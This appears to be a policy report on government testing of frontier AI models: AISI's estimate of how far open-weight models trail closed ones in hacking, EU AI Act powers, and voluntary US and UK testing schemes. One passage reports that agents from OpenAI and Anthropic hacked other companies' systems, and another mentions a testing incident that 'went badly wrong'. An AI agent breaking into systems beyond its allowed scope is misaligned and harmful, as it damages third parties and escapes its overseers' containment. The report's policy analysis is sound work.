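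AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking. It matched each open-weight model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. On short tasks, each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On "The Last Ones", most models had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

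| Open-weight model | Comparison on short tasks | Comparison on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro was therefore more than 7 months behind. The 4-to-7-month range applies to GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested at the time. The range comes from two kinds of test and is not a margin of error.

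AISI's earlier estimate of the gap, 6 to 10 months, came from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI has not published those tests in the same detail, so it is hard to judge how much of the change came from the choice of models. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models in 2026, so it may have slightly overestimated how far behind they were.

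The estimate also depends on when AISI made it. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched a closed model from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made large jumps in April. If open-weight models took until January 2027 to match Mythos Preview, the gap at that level would be nine months. The 4-month figure measures only how quickly open-weight models matched closed models from before those jumps.

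Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. That gap fits AISI's estimate. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. The gap was shorter by that measure, although Mythos Preview succeeded more often and was much better at building exploits.

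A lower price can make a weaker model more attractive to attackers. At advertised prices, a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI did not use the developers' own services to run the open-weight models, so the actual costs may differ.

AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models from the date the public can use a closed model. If companies have much stronger models that they haven't released, open-weight models are further behind the true frontier than AISI estimates. That would give defenders more time, but only if the companies or the government told them what the unreleased models could do.

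### Compulsory testing in Europe

The European Union has given its officials powers that American and British officials lack. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their market access, as The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers come from the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. They therefore cover some models that the American scheme leaves out:

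| Kind of model | American scheme | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed American model | Developer can submit it before release | Commission can evaluate it once it is on the EU market |
| American open-weight model | Exempt in August 2026, possibly included later | Commission can evaluate it once it is on the EU market |
| Chinese model | Not invited, but CAISI tests some after release | Commission can evaluate it once it is on the EU market |
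| Model kept inside the company | No release to start the access period, though agencies see some | Disputed, because of an exemption for research |

The last row may soon be tested. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies' systems, the Commission reportedly asked both developers how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption means the law doesn't cover such testing, according to The Next Web. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies as soon as that month.

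The power to demand a model is also of limited use without good tests, which can take months to build. To learn as much as AISI could from the same model, the Commission would need equally good tests, or outside experts who had them. The Act's powers mostly apply after a model reaches the market, by which time a voluntary scheme might already have produced a result.

Britain has good tests but no comparable power to make developers submit models. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. AISI will therefore probably depend on developers' consent for some time.

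CAISI's position is weaker still. Its duties, including managing the voluntary agreements and testing foreign models, are not written into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so a future administration could drop them without asking Congress. The article also questions whether more money alone would give the centre the authority it needs.

### Is voluntary access better?

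Microsoft, which signed with CAISI in May, says that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavour with governments" (the BBC's *US to safety test new AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). A practical reason to agree is that testers get much better results if the developer removes the safeguards, explains how the model works and fixes technical problems quickly. A company that hands over a model only because the law requires it might do none of this, and the model could then score below its real capability.

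NIST similarly argues that its agreements help companies and officials share information, lead to voluntary product improvements, and are flexible enough for the government to respond quickly as AI advances. Legislation usually takes much longer. The White House had a framework within two months of the executive order, while Britain still has no bill.

Companies that cooperate can also share information that a fixed set of compulsory hacking tests might have missed, such as their warnings about encryption. VandeHei calls the government's handling of those warnings "smart, proactive thinking".

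Developers with something to hide can stay out of an opt-in scheme. So far this has mattered less than it might have, because the companies with the strongest known models have taken part. Meta's models were probably less of a worry, if the Journal's sources were right that they might not qualify for review. The problem could grow if a less cooperative company developed the strongest model, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because they don't know who is taking part.

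Companies can also withdraw from testing. After AISI's July incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic kept a new Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek. It may have had good reason, since those tests had just gone badly wrong. AISI has also published results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the two did not stop working together entirely. But a developer could pause testing just when a model had become more dangerous, and AISI could not compel it to continue.

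Critics also worry about bargaining between the government and AI companies. KQ2, an American television station, describes the export controls on Anthropic's models as a "cudgel" that the administration used because it had no system of regulation or oversight. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed a group of models while officials finished the framework.

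A company in this position might offer access to win favour with the government, and officials might be lenient with a company whose help they need. No public evidence shows that either has affected a test result. But outsiders can't see the framework or the classified results, so they would be unlikely to find out if it had.

Anthropic, one of the first two companies to volunteer, also supports a law that would let the government block unsafe models under clear rules. Such a law could cover Meta and other American developers that might not volunteer. It would have much less effect on a Chinese company such as Moonshot, which can publish a model's weights from outside the United States before any American official has tested the model.
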